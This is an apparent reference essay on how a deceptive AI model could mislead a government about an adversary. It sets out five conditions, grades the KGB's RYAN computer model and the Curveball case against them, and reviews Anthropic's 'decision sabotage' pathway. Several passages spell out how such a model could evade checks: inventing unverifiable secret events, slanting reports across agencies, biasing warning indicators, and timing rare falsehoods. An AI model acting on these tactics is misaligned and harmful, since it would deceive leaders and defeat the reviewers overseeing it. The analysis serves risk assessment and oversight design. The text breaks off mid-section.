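# How much access and reliance an AI would need to shift a leadership's view of an adversary

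## How leaders learn about adversaries, and five conditions for misleading them

Government intelligence is information about foreign states and other rivals that specialists collect and interpret for the people who have to act on it. A head of government and the few officials who decide with them on war and peace (the leadership) see very little of an adversary directly. They follow the news and occasionally meet the adversary's leaders, but much of the rest of what they learn comes from reports written by other people.

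*AI and Expertise* (2026), by a counterintelligence analyst with the pen name William Martin, describes learning about an adversary as a task that decision-makers delegate. They rely on an intelligence service both to observe the adversary and to interpret what it observes. A policymaker can't sit in on another government's foreign policy meetings, and a military planner can't walk up to an enemy's missile system. But the service can recruit a source who attends the meetings, and it can photograph the missiles by satellite.

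Whoever gathers and interprets intelligence for a leadership can make mistakes or lie. For most of history, people did this work. By 2024 both the CIA and Britain's MI6 were using artificial intelligence, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), and its role has grown since. The question here is what position an AI model that set out to mislead would need among a leadership's informants to change what that leadership believes about an adversary.

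### From a photograph to a briefing

*How the IC Works*, a public page of the US intelligence community (18 organisations, including the CIA), divides intelligence work into planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation.

Suppose the president's advisers want to know whether a rival state is readying its missile forces for war. Their request is the planning step, and the agencies turn it into collection tasks. A satellite photographs a missile base, a listening station picks up radio traffic nearby, and a recruited source passes on barracks gossip. Each is raw intelligence, meaning a single image, intercept, document or source report that nobody has yet assessed alongside the others. Processing makes the material usable. Translators put the radio traffic into English, and an officer writes up the gossip in a standard form with some context.

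Analysts then combine the collected information into a judgement. They might conclude that missile launchers have left the base, most likely for an annual exercise but possibly to prepare for an attack. The written judgement becomes finished intelligence when the agency disseminates it to officials, sometimes in the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary for the president and a few senior officials. Evaluation continues throughout, and readers' questions start the process again. Analysts also request new collection to fill gaps they notice, so whoever writes the finished product has some influence over what the agencies look for next.

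Much of the analysis is lost before it reaches a leader. The president in the example may read only three sentences about launchers. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, leaders usually don't see the rival explanations the analyst considered or the biases the analyst weighed in each source. They can question the conclusion but can't easily tell what the writer left out.

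In real agencies, these steps overlap. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes a framework in which people and AI systems would carry out collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time. This would presumably save time, but it might also remove some of the handovers where one person notices another's mistake.

### Where AI now sits on the path

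Intelligence agencies already use AI at most of these steps. Near the start, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery and maps, uses it to sift pictures and send alerts to analysts, collectors and other systems, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. These alerts affect which picture a person opens first. The CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year, including data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

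In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but would not do their thinking for them (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). It may be hard to keep those tasks separate from the thinking. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Debora Pfaff (2026) argues that generative AI, which she calls a "co-author of analytic reasoning", affects how analysts frame a problem well before anyone reaches a conclusion. In the launcher example, a model that opens its draft with "possible reasons for the dispersal" has already steered the analyst past the question of whether anything unusual happened.

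AI now produces some finished intelligence too. Ellis disclosed that the CIA had recently produced an intelligence report with no human involvement. NGA had already done this with imagery. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a standard label for products that no human hands had touched. He named the president among the readers who need to see that label, according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. Software that picks out objects in satellite pictures could not plausibly deceive leaders on purpose, but the output of a more general model could one day reach them by the same route.

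### Error, manipulation and deception

A leadership can end up with a false belief through AI in three quite different ways.

One is unintentional error, where a model misreads a source or fills a gap with a plausible guess. Pfaff warns that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, in language so authoritative that analysts may give them too much weight.

Another is manipulation by an outside party, who might forge a video or plant false documents where a model will find them. Frank Bradley, a senior US special operations leader, complained in August 2026 that hostile actors with simple AI tools were wearing down leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One (2026). His own staff had played pranks with AI fakes, and he thought people outside the inner circle probably couldn't have spotted them. Bradley worried about doubt as well as false belief.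 Leaders who know that anything might be fake may also dismiss true reports.

The model itself may also be deceptive, which here means that it knowingly gives its users a false or slanted picture to serve an aim they did not give it. There is real but indirect evidence that models might do this. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (February 2026) reported that researchers testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found it more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants in some test environments. The researchers had told it to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly, so the result is better evidence of what the model could do under such instructions than of what it would do to its own users unprompted.

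Sabotage of a model's training falls on the border between manipulation and deception. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment that emerges by itself from misalignment that someone engineers, and it rates the engineered kind as a low risk. According to the summary in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), one reason is that few people would have a motive. That reasoning applies poorly to a model inside an intelligence agency, since a rival state would have an obvious motive. A model that acts on a planted aim counts as deceptive here, because it needs the same position to succeed wherever the aim came from.

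No publicly known case shows a model deliberately misleading a government about an adversary, so most of the evidence on this kind of deception comes from honest errors and outside manipulation. Accidents are useful evidence of how a false report could reach a commander, because an accidental falsehood has to get past the same reviewers as a deliberate lie. They are much weaker evidence of how a deceptive model would behave. Such a model could choose claims that nobody can check, which an accident does only by chance. It would also have to keep its story consistent and hide a purpose that an accident doesn't have.

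### A belief about an event and a view of intentions

A deceiver will find it harder to give leaders a false view of an adversary's intentions than a false belief about an event, but the false view is also harder to correct. One report can convince leaders that launchers left a base on Tuesday, and one good photograph can prove that the launchers never moved. The view that a state means to attack rests on years of events and impressions, and no photograph can settle whether it is right.

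The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines how leaders form views of adversaries in three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany, the Carter administration facing the Soviet Union, and Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She found that intelligence organisations inferred intentions largely from military hardware, while political leaders mostly relied on their existing beliefs, their own theories of how states behave, and vivid personal impressions, including of a counterpart's mannerisms and tone of voice.

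She did not find US decision-makers in either Cold War case using the National Intelligence Estimates, the coordinated judgements of the US intelligence agencies, to draw conclusions about Soviet intentions. Stansfield Turner, Carter's intelligence director, recalled that when briefing the president he had to bear in mind that Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, while Turner never had. Some officials never changed their views. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, still saw the Soviet Union as expansionist even after Mikhail Gorbachev made sacrifices to reassure the West.

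This makes misleading leaders harder for a deceiver who can use only formal written estimates. But Yarhi-Milo also found that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan drastically changed Carter's beliefs, because of its scale and its emotional toll on him. So a belief about an event can change a leader's view of an adversary's intentions if the event is dramatic enough. Written intelligence has sometimes mattered too. British decision-makers in the 1930s appear to have relied on human-source reports from their secret service, and much less on the military chiefs' strategic reviews.

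An invasion is hard to invent because anyone can see whether it happened. A deceiver would do better to invent secret events that a leadership learns of only through its agencies, such as a missile dispersal or an order that a source overheard. It would also do better to feed an existing suspicion. In Yarhi-Milo's cases, more hawkish officials were quicker to read an adversary's actions as hostile, so they would probably be the easiest to convince with a false alarm.

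### The five conditions

To mislead leaders, a deceptive model would need to have broad access to data, persist across tasks, write finished products, work without independent corroboration, and be close to top-level briefings.

Broad data access makes an AI's lie less likely to be contradicted by other evidence. A model that has seen only one folder of documents can't check whether an intercept in another agency contradicts its story. A model with access across agencies could fit its story to the rest of the evidence and choose claims that nobody is in a position to refute.

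Persistence matters because one slanted summary among thousands will probably have little effect. Leaders form a view of an adversary's intentions over months, so the slant has to recur in the same direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 judged that sabotaging decisions inside a major government would require frequent misaligned actions. Stored memory could supply the consistency, but it isn't essential, because copies of one model share the same dispositions and may lean the same way without communicating. US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Pacific, shows how concentrated use can become. In March 2026, after the administration banned Anthropic's tools across the government, the command's resources director, Bob Stephenson, spoke about the trouble with concentrating on one model and then losing it, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all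 in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026). The ban also shows that persistence can end abruptly for reasons unrelated to the model's behavior.

A model that writes the product controls what to emphasize and what to omit. It can mislead even when every sentence is accurate, by dropping the innocent explanation or changing "possible" to "likely". A person who drafts from the model's summary, or seriously rewrites its draft, regains some of that control.

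A deceiver needs the target to lack independent corroboration, meaning support from a source or analyst whose information did not pass through whatever is being checked. The deception fails if an analyst opens the original photograph and sees the launchers still parked. Asking the same model again proves little, and two agencies that use it may issue matching reports that look like separate confirmation. People also skip checks. Pfaff expects that analysts under time pressure may accept AI-generated content uncritically, and psychologists call the tendency to take a machine's answer over one's own evidence automation bias.

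The closer an AI is to top-level briefings, the fewer people might notice misleading text. Analysts, editors and briefers handle a working-level assistant's text before any of it reaches a president, and each may cut it, soften it or ask where it came from. Even a leader who reads a model's words directly may not be persuaded, because, as Yarhi-Milo documented, leaders often trust their own impressions over what they read.

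The table gives the anchors for grading a case as absent, partial or full on each condition. The scale is this reference's own.

| Condition | Absent | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad data access | One set of documents | One command's holdings | Classified sources across agencies |
| Persistence across tasks | A single session | Repeated use by one unit | Months of use across agencies |
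| Authorship of finished products | Summaries | Whole drafts that a person reviews | Products with no human author |
| No independent corroboration | People analyse the raw sources separately | People check with the same tool | Nobody checks before use |
| Closeness to top-level briefings | Working-level use | Output feeds products that feed the briefing | The leader reads the output directly |

"Absent" marks the low end of the scale and doesn't mean zero influence, since even summarizing involves choosing what to include. In the corroboration row, "full" means that checking is entirely missing. The grades describe a model's position and don't measure its honesty. A single product can also get different grades on different conditions. NGA's machine-generated imagery reports rate full on authorship, but Whitworth said that a human may still need to double-check the model in work such as targeting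 and warning. Warning of an attack is the kind of report most likely to change leaders' minds quickly.

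## The Soviet computer model that estimated the risk of an American attack, 1981 to 1984

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, ran a programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its NATO allies. The KGB called it RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack" (American documents often call it VRYAN, where the V stands for "surprise"). The programme combined a computer model that scored Soviet strength against American strength with a worldwide search by KGB officers for signs of a coming attack. The model's results reportedly went to the Soviet leadership every month, so the case offers some evidence of how regular input from a machine can affect a leadership's view of an adversary. Nothing suggests that anyone designed the model to deceive.

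The fullest account of the model is in the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which the US government declassified in 2015 with many passages blacked out. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, but it never saw the model's individual data, and it qualified many of the details with "reportedly". The deletions hide most of the sources, so outsiders can't tell how many people the figures came from.

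### How the model scored the two sides

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s. The KGB told the Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Union, that the balance with the United States had become too complicated to assess without a model. The Politburo approved, and the model went into service in 1979.

The model's database held 40,000 weighted elements covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. The State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves, and about 200 KGB employees entered new data.

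The program set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored Soviet power as a percentage of it. The specialists considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60, and 70 gave a desirable margin. The critical threshold was 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

Because the scale was relative, the score could fall while the Soviet Union grew. If the score was 60, and Soviet power then rose by 5% while American power rose by 20%, the score would fall to 52.5.

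If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly blacked-out sentence mentions a preemptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling that low. But the board found no apparent link between the model and military operational plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its results.

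The score led to a fear of attack only because KGB analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. None of the published details suggests that the model tested whether American leaders wanted a war. The KGB had built the program on the habit, described by Yarhi-Milo, of inferring intentions from military hardware.

The model's score may have been roughly right. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their wartime objectives required. Soviet leaders could therefore have received a fair estimate of their own weakness and still drawn a false conclusion about their adversary. The board suspected that a number especially appealed to the top leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, which is plausible but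 is a guess about their psychology.

### How officers abroad came to confirm the fear

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war. In a speech from that year, posted by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, he said the KGB's "main objective" was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. He gave a special KGB institute until November to start sending requirements to officers abroad, some of whom thought the requirements were poor because they had been rushed.

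The requirements listed what officers should look for. A later catalogue, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), covered political and military activity, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. The signs included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock, according to the historian Simon Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Many of these also happen in peacetime.

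In February 1983 Moscow ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. None of the political officers who concentrated on RYAN in the London station believed that an attack was imminent. The board learned this from sources including Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain. Two of the political officers told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought the station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy headquarters.

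The best-documented examples come from March 1984. The London station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to Moscow as top priority, marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on its list, and headquarters singled out that report for praise. KGB field reports usually didn't name their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow might not have known that a message came from a newspaper. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study by the agency's historian Benjamin Fischer, concluded that the KGB had abandoned proper tradecraft in collecting for RYAN.

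The board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which the leaders' worry produced more reports, which increased their worry. This is plausible because officers could find many of the signs even when no attack was being prepared. The final list, which the KGB and its allies settled only in 1986, had 292 signs. If each had a one-in-ten chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight, officers would find about 29 of them. That number would alarm anyone who didn't know it was normal. Moscow could have learned what was normal from the compulsory reports of "nothing new", but officers in London often failed to send them, and Moscow rewarded officers who found something.

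The KGB noticed part of the problem. In August 1984 Major General Shapkin, a deputy head of its foreign intelligence arm, met officials of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, in Berlin. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence, recorded the talks in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984). Shapkin warned against being deceived by a large number of indicators. He added that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might not produce every sign on the list. Selected station chiefs would get tasks derived from the list instead of the list itself, partly to avoid "boilerplate language". This may have made the reports less repetitive, but headquarters still told them where to look. More than two years later, the KGB (1986) was still including West European police measures against terrorism in its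 monthly report on signs of a nuclear attack.

The London officers' reports for RYAN were poor corroboration, even though they had separate sources. The blood drive and the missile exercise were real, and news of them had not passed through the KGB's computer. But headquarters had chosen in advance which facts would reach it and what they would mean, so the reporting was not free to turn up evidence against the warning, as a check must be. Iraq's supposed weapons, by contrast, became the standard example of several reports that trace back to one source.

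### How frightened the leadership was

Historians disagree about how much any of this affected the Soviet leaders. The debate centres on Able Archer 83, an exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons.

The board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, but found it hard to gauge how much. From 4 to 10 November, Soviet air forces in the region stopped all flights except intelligence missions. Crews moved nuclear weapons to their units by helicopter, and Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than in earlier years. The board also relied on changes outside that week. The navy had cut the time its duty submarines needed to launch missiles, and in January 1983 Moscow added a new alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress. These measures were costly and some were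 secret, so propaganda is a weak explanation. But they could reflect either ordinary caution about a stronger opponent or an expectation of attack.

Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, who edited a book of documents on the exercise, goes further, arguing that the Soviets feared Able Archer could be cover for a real attack and were preparing for one. The Archive has pointed out that some features of the 1983 exercise, including new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, matched the KGB's own warning signs. This makes a misreading possible, but the KGB's list was so long that a match is weak evidence that one happened. In another posting, the Archive answered "both" to the question of whether the fear was real or propaganda.

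Miles thinks the war scare is largely a myth. Using archives from across the former Soviet bloc, he found that RYAN was still a research project in November 1983. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYAN "have yet to be taken". Wolf's note supports this, since the KGB set up its lead unit for RYAN only in July 1984.

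Miles also cites evidence of what the leaders believed. In July 1981, less than two months after his alarming speech to the KGB, Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". The Politburo's first two meetings after the exercise dealt mostly with domestic matters, and Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention. The Soviets also had better sources than indicators such as blood drives. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war, and a Soviet general recalled that the military listened every hour to NATO's circuit for nuclear release orders.

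Miles says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use, and argues that frightened commanders would not have relaxed at that point. According to the board, the flight suspension lasted until 10 November, which would weaken that argument.

Neither side's evidence is complete. Miles traces the claim that RYAN set off a panic over Able Archer to Gordievsky, and nobody has found an archival copy of the urgent telegram he remembered. The board had other sources on the leaders' general fears, but the deletions make them impossible to assess. Miles relies heavily on retired officials, some of whom had reason to play down a panic, and the KGB's main archives have never been generally open. Andropov, who had led the country since November 1982, was too ill to attend meetings that autumn. His security detail recalled no emergency visits to his sickbed,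 but that is weak evidence of what he thought. On balance, Soviet leaders do seem to have had a general fear of American superiority, but it is doubtful that they expected an attack in November 1983.

The two accounts also seem to disagree about whether the computer was sending monthly results to the Politburo or was still in development, but they may be describing different systems. Wolf's note covers unfinished systems for transmitting and evaluating incoming reports and doesn't mention a score out of 100. The KGB could have had a working strength model from 1979 and an unfinished warning system in 1984, though this is only a possible explanation.

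The evidence that the score itself changed anyone's mind is even weaker. The board called RYAN a probable major factor in the leaders' perceptions, but also wrote that the model's influence on the Politburo was "not clear". KGB officers' concern also didn't follow the score closely. The score was 45 in 1984, close to the danger line, but by the middle of that year the officers sensed that the urgency was fading, and by early 1985 they no longer took the threat of surprise attack seriously. According to the board, this was because the expected attack hadn't come, the search had found nothing concrete, and some of the most suspicious leaders had gone.

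Soviet officers could also overrule a machine. On 26 September 1983 a satellite warning system indicated a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged it a false alarm, and Miles recounts that the General Staff accepted his judgement straight away.

### The position the model held

The grades depend on whose account is right.

| Condition | If the board is right | If Miles is right |
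|---|---|---|
| Broad data access | Full | Partial |
| Persistence across tasks | Full | Partial |
| Authorship of finished products | Partial | Absent |
| No independent corroboration | Partial | Absent |
| Closeness to top-level briefings | Partial | Absent |

According to the board, the model drew on secret data from several parts of the state and ran for years. Authorship and closeness are partial because KGB staff presumably wrote the model-based reports that the Politburo received, and nothing indicates that members read the model's output directly. Corroboration is partial because much of the apparent support came from officers working from headquarters' list, although Rupp and the radio monitors provided a real check. According to Miles, the system was unfinished, was housed in a research institute and had little access to leaders, and human sources did the important work.

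Even the higher grades of access and reliance had an uncertain effect on belief. The model's monthly estimate reached people near the top of the Soviet government, but this was evidently not enough to keep leaders afraid once events suggested an attack was less likely. The leaders who received the estimate were already suspicious, so it is hard to tell how much it changed what they would have believed anyway.

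Cases without a deceiver, such as the KGB's model, are poor evidence of whether a deceptive AI would get caught, but this one suggests where such an AI might do the most damage with the least lying. A small bias spread across 40,000 weights would be hard for any reviewer to spot, and every fact in the database could still be true. Influence over the collection requirements might be even more useful to the AI. If it helped choose the warning signs, it could pick ones that are common in peacetime, and honest officers would then send in true reports that seemed to confirm its story.

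## Iraq's supposed weapons and a single human source, 2000 to 2003

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies reported with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and said it had mobile facilities for making them. Both judgements were wrong. The claim about mobile facilities rested almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. Because he lied deliberately, his case is better evidence than the KGB's computer model of how a lie gets past the people who should catch it.

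Two official inquiries reconstructed what happened. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, published its *Case Study* as part of its 2005 report.

### How the story reached Washington

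US intelligence learned of Curveball in early 2000 from a foreign intelligence service that was questioning him. The published inquiries don't name the service, but the journalists Drogin and Goetz identified it as Germany's BND. The Germans passed his statements to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, which circulated them to the other US agencies. The commission counted almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001, and the Senate committee received 112.

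The BND would not let American officers question him, saying that he refused to speak to Americans. Only one American intelligence official met him before the war, in May 2000, to look for medical signs that he had been near biological agents. The test was inconclusive. He spoke in English and Arabic, interpreters translated his words into another European language, and DIA officers translated them back into English before they reached Washington.

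The DIA did not try to check whether the source was telling the truth. Its officers considered themselves a "conduit" and left the checking to the analysts who read the reports. But the analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, and it was. The October 2002 estimate called him "credible", which apparently meant only that his story met those two standards, though an ordinary reader would have taken it to mean that he was reliable.

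The official wording grew more confident. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that a single source suggested Iraq was producing biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By September 2002 CIA director George Tenet was telling senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units. The October estimate credited the claim to multiple sources, although the other sources had supplied only one report each. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, and analysts began using it again in July.

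### The warnings and where they stopped

The American who met Curveball noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. The American mentioned his concerns informally at the CIA. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path that the mobile trailers supposedly used. In April 2002 another service told the CIA that much of the story was probably true, but that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators.

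The CIA's biological weapons analysts knew about these problems and still believed him. They speculated that the wall might be a temporary structure, put up to fool satellites.

A stronger warning came over lunch that autumn. According to the head of the CIA division that dealt with the BND, a German representative told him that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny this in public. The division chief said he passed the warning on, but he thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

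On 19 December one of his officers argued at a CIA meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst argued just as strongly that Curveball was reliable. The aide who had called the meeting considered the analyst the "master" of the case and played down the doubts in his written summary.

Witnesses disagree about whether the division chief warned the CIA's leaders about Curveball. He said that he warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, in person, and raised the problem with Tenet by telephone the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the United Nations on 5 February 2003. McLaughlin did not remember the warning, and Tenet said they did not discuss Curveball on the call. The WMD Commission was confident that some version of the doubts had reached McLaughlin, but it found that the criticism weakened as it moved up the agency. It found no evidence that the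 CIA's leaders told Powell about the doubts, though he had spent days trying to remove weak material from his speech. According to the National Security Archive, his claim about mobile laboratories rested mainly on Curveball.

Some officials knew that Curveball was unreliable but not that the case depended on him, while others who knew it depended on him said that nobody had told them about the doubts. Something similar could happen with an AI model if the engineers who know its faults don't know which briefings rely on it.

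The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and in May the agency withdrew his reports. He had claimed to be present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed he was not in Iraq then. BND officials later told Drogin and Goetz that he had never claimed to make germ weapons or to see anyone else make them. If so, others added part of the falsehood as his story was passed on, but the officials' statement is hard to reconcile with his account of the accident.

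CIA investigators thought the source had lied to win permanent asylum, and they found no sign that anyone had directed him. His lie changed an official judgement about Iraq, though he probably didn't intend that.

### How the daily briefs made the case look stronger

The October estimate was 90 pages long, nearly twice the usual length. The President's Daily Brief covered the same subject in short articles with headlines, and the commission thought it was even more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate. Some headlines made stronger claims than the text beneath them. The briefs often didn't indicate any uncertainty, and included information from the known fabricator months after the DIA's notice.

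Repetition added to the problem. A reader who sees the same claim in several briefs may think new evidence keeps arriving, even when every item traces back to one source. Officials' requests for more detail also produced more items, since the answers usually came back in the same format, and other readers could take the growing number as a sign that the subject was important. The commission suggested that months of confident daily items may also have led policymakers to read more certainty into the October estimate than its writers intended.

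This account of how readers responded is plausible, but the commission did not measure their response. It saw only a limited selection of the briefs, and its mandate did not cover how policymakers used intelligence. The White House refused to show the Senate committee any of the briefs. According to UPI (2005), Robb said senior officials read the brief only to learn what would drive the president's schedule that day. If he was right, a false item could affect what these officials discussed before it persuaded any of them.

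### The arithmetic of corroboration

A report is evidence for a claim if the report is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. If an analyst gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, the odds are 1 to 19. A report that is ten times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false raises those odds to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. A second independent report of the same strength raises the probability to about 84%, and a third raises it to about 98%.

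If all three reports come from the same person, the second and third add almost no evidence, because someone who has told a story once will probably repeat it whether or not it is true. The probability should therefore stay at about 34%. A reader who treats the reports as independent will be nearly certain of something that is probably false.

Even 34% is too high if Curveball was a determined liar who would have told the same story whether or not the laboratories existed. In that case, his reports were not evidence that they existed, and the probability should have stayed at 5%.

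The analysts who worked on Iraq's biological weapons knew that about 100 of their reports came from one man, but readers who saw the sources described only as "multiple" did not. Countries can also mistake one source for several. Western intelligence services shared reports about Iraq without always identifying the sources, and the commission thought this was one reason the services all seemed to agree.

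### If the common source is an AI model

Suppose three agencies have independent evidence: a satellite photograph, an intercepted call and a report from a recruited source. If all three use the same AI model to write up their evidence, a deceptive model, or an honest one with a consistent error, could slant all three reports in the same direction. Anyone who checked the sources would still find that they were independent.

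Even a small chance that the model slants all the reports makes a large difference. In an invented example, each report from a sound model has a 90% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 9% chance if it is false. If the claim starts at a 5% probability, three supporting reports raise it to 98%, as before. A 1% chance that the model would make all three support the claim regardless of the evidence lowers that to about 78%. A 10% chance lowers it to about 28%, which is less than a single sound report would justify. More reports wouldn't remove the problem, because a slanted model could slant those too.

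In 2004 the CIA began giving analysts fuller descriptions of its human sources, partly so that they could tell whether matching reports came from separate sources or from the same one. If reports passed through a shared AI model, analysts would also need to know which system had processed each report.

Analysts could still check the model's reports against the original photograph, but they might find fewer mistakes than in Curveball's reports. Curveball had no access to American satellite images, and he described trailers taking a route that a wall blocked. A model with access to the images could describe a route that avoided the wall.

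### Whether the leadership needed persuading

The main objection to using Iraq as an example is that the leadership already leaned towards war and used the intelligence only to support a decision it would have made anyway. Some evidence supports this. Colby and Baker (2014), in *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, write that by 2002 the Bush administration had concluded that Iraq was a major threat. The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'* reports that President Bush and other top officials sometimes overlooked warnings and overstated the intelligence. The agencies' judgements became much firmer in 2002, a shift that "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence by policymakers, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004).

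The commission found no case of an analyst changing a judgement under political pressure. Its evidence came largely from the analysts themselves, who had reason to deny it. The commission also described a climate in which many analysts expected war and some thought dissent would be unwelcome.

The best reply to this objection is that the leaders of 2002 can't have caused the original mistake. Curveball's claims reached senior policymakers in the spring of 2000, before Bush took office, and the agencies had raised their assessment of Iraq's biological weapons programme by the end of that year. The objection still seems right about the leaders' general view of Iraq, since they hardly needed Curveball to think that Saddam Hussein was dangerous. Curveball gave them a specific and frightening detail, and made them much more certain of it than the evidence justified.

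A similar leaning among the analysts made Curveball's claims easier to believe. A State Department analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that American specialists already expected biological weapons programmes to move into smaller, mobile facilities, and called this "a built-in bias". When searches found no mobile laboratories, a CIA memo cited this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

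Strengthening a belief like this is easier than reversing it. If leaders think a claim is 50% likely, one report of the strength used above raises their estimate to 91%. But if they are already 95% sure, an equally strong report against it still leaves them 66% sure. In practice they may move even less, because people who expect an adversary to hide things can explain away almost any contrary evidence. Organisations also defend their past judgements. One CIA analyst, who concluded in late 2003 that Curveball had lied, said that his office director accused him of "making waves" and that his superiors later asked him to leave the office.

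### The position Curveball held

| Condition | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broad data access | Absent | He had no access to the agencies' other intelligence |
| Persistence across tasks | Full | Several agencies used his reports for more than two years, though only on one subject |
| Authorship of finished products | Absent | Analysts wrote every assessment |
| No independent corroboration | Partial | Analysts checked his story for plausibility, but the DIA never vetted him |
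| Closeness to top-level briefings | Partial | His claims fed assessments for senior officials |

Curveball changed what the agencies told their leaders without broad access or authorship. The analysts built much of the case themselves by connecting his story to other evidence and explaining away what didn't fit. They might not have done this for a claim they found surprising. A model trying to plant an unwelcome belief would probably have to build more of the case itself, and would need the access and authorship that Curveball lacked.

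## Anthropic's analysis of a model that misleads a government

Anthropic has published the most explicit analysis of how an AI model might mislead a government. It appears in a series of reports on whether Claude could help cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes. The series began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), which focused on Claude Opus 4.

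Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* lists nine "pathways" by which a model could create the conditions for a later catastrophe. The last is "decision sabotage within major governments". On this pathway, a model that can shape the information and ideas reaching important decision-makers uses that influence to steer government actions towards its own interests, which might include more freedom to act.

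A false picture of a rival would fit this pathway well, though the pathway isn't specific to foreign adversaries. For example, a government that thinks a rival is about to overtake it might give its AI systems more authority and less supervision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 estimates that governments account for a large majority of the sabotage risk that doesn't come from using the company's models inside AI companies.

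### What the model would have to do

Anthropic rates each pathway on how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single act would be (complexity). It rates decision sabotage as high in frequency and moderate in complexity. The model would have to choose strategically what to show decision-makers and their advisers over many interactions, without becoming obvious enough to worry anyone. Hiding a weakness in the company's software would take only a few acts, but they would be very difficult.

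In October, Anthropic thought that the model would have to mislead the government "at nearly every applicable opportunity". By February, it had softened this to "many interactions". The change matters because much of Anthropic's confidence comes from the idea that a model can't misbehave constantly without being caught.

Assuming high frequency makes sense for a leadership's view of an adversary's intentions, which forms over months, but much less sense for a belief about a single event. One false report of a missile launch at the wrong moment might be enough. Anthropic's government pathway has no separate rating for a rare, well-timed falsehood, although the company analyses rare acts of sabotage against its own research.

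Nobody has reported a real model in the position that Anthropic describes, so the grades below apply to what its scenario requires.

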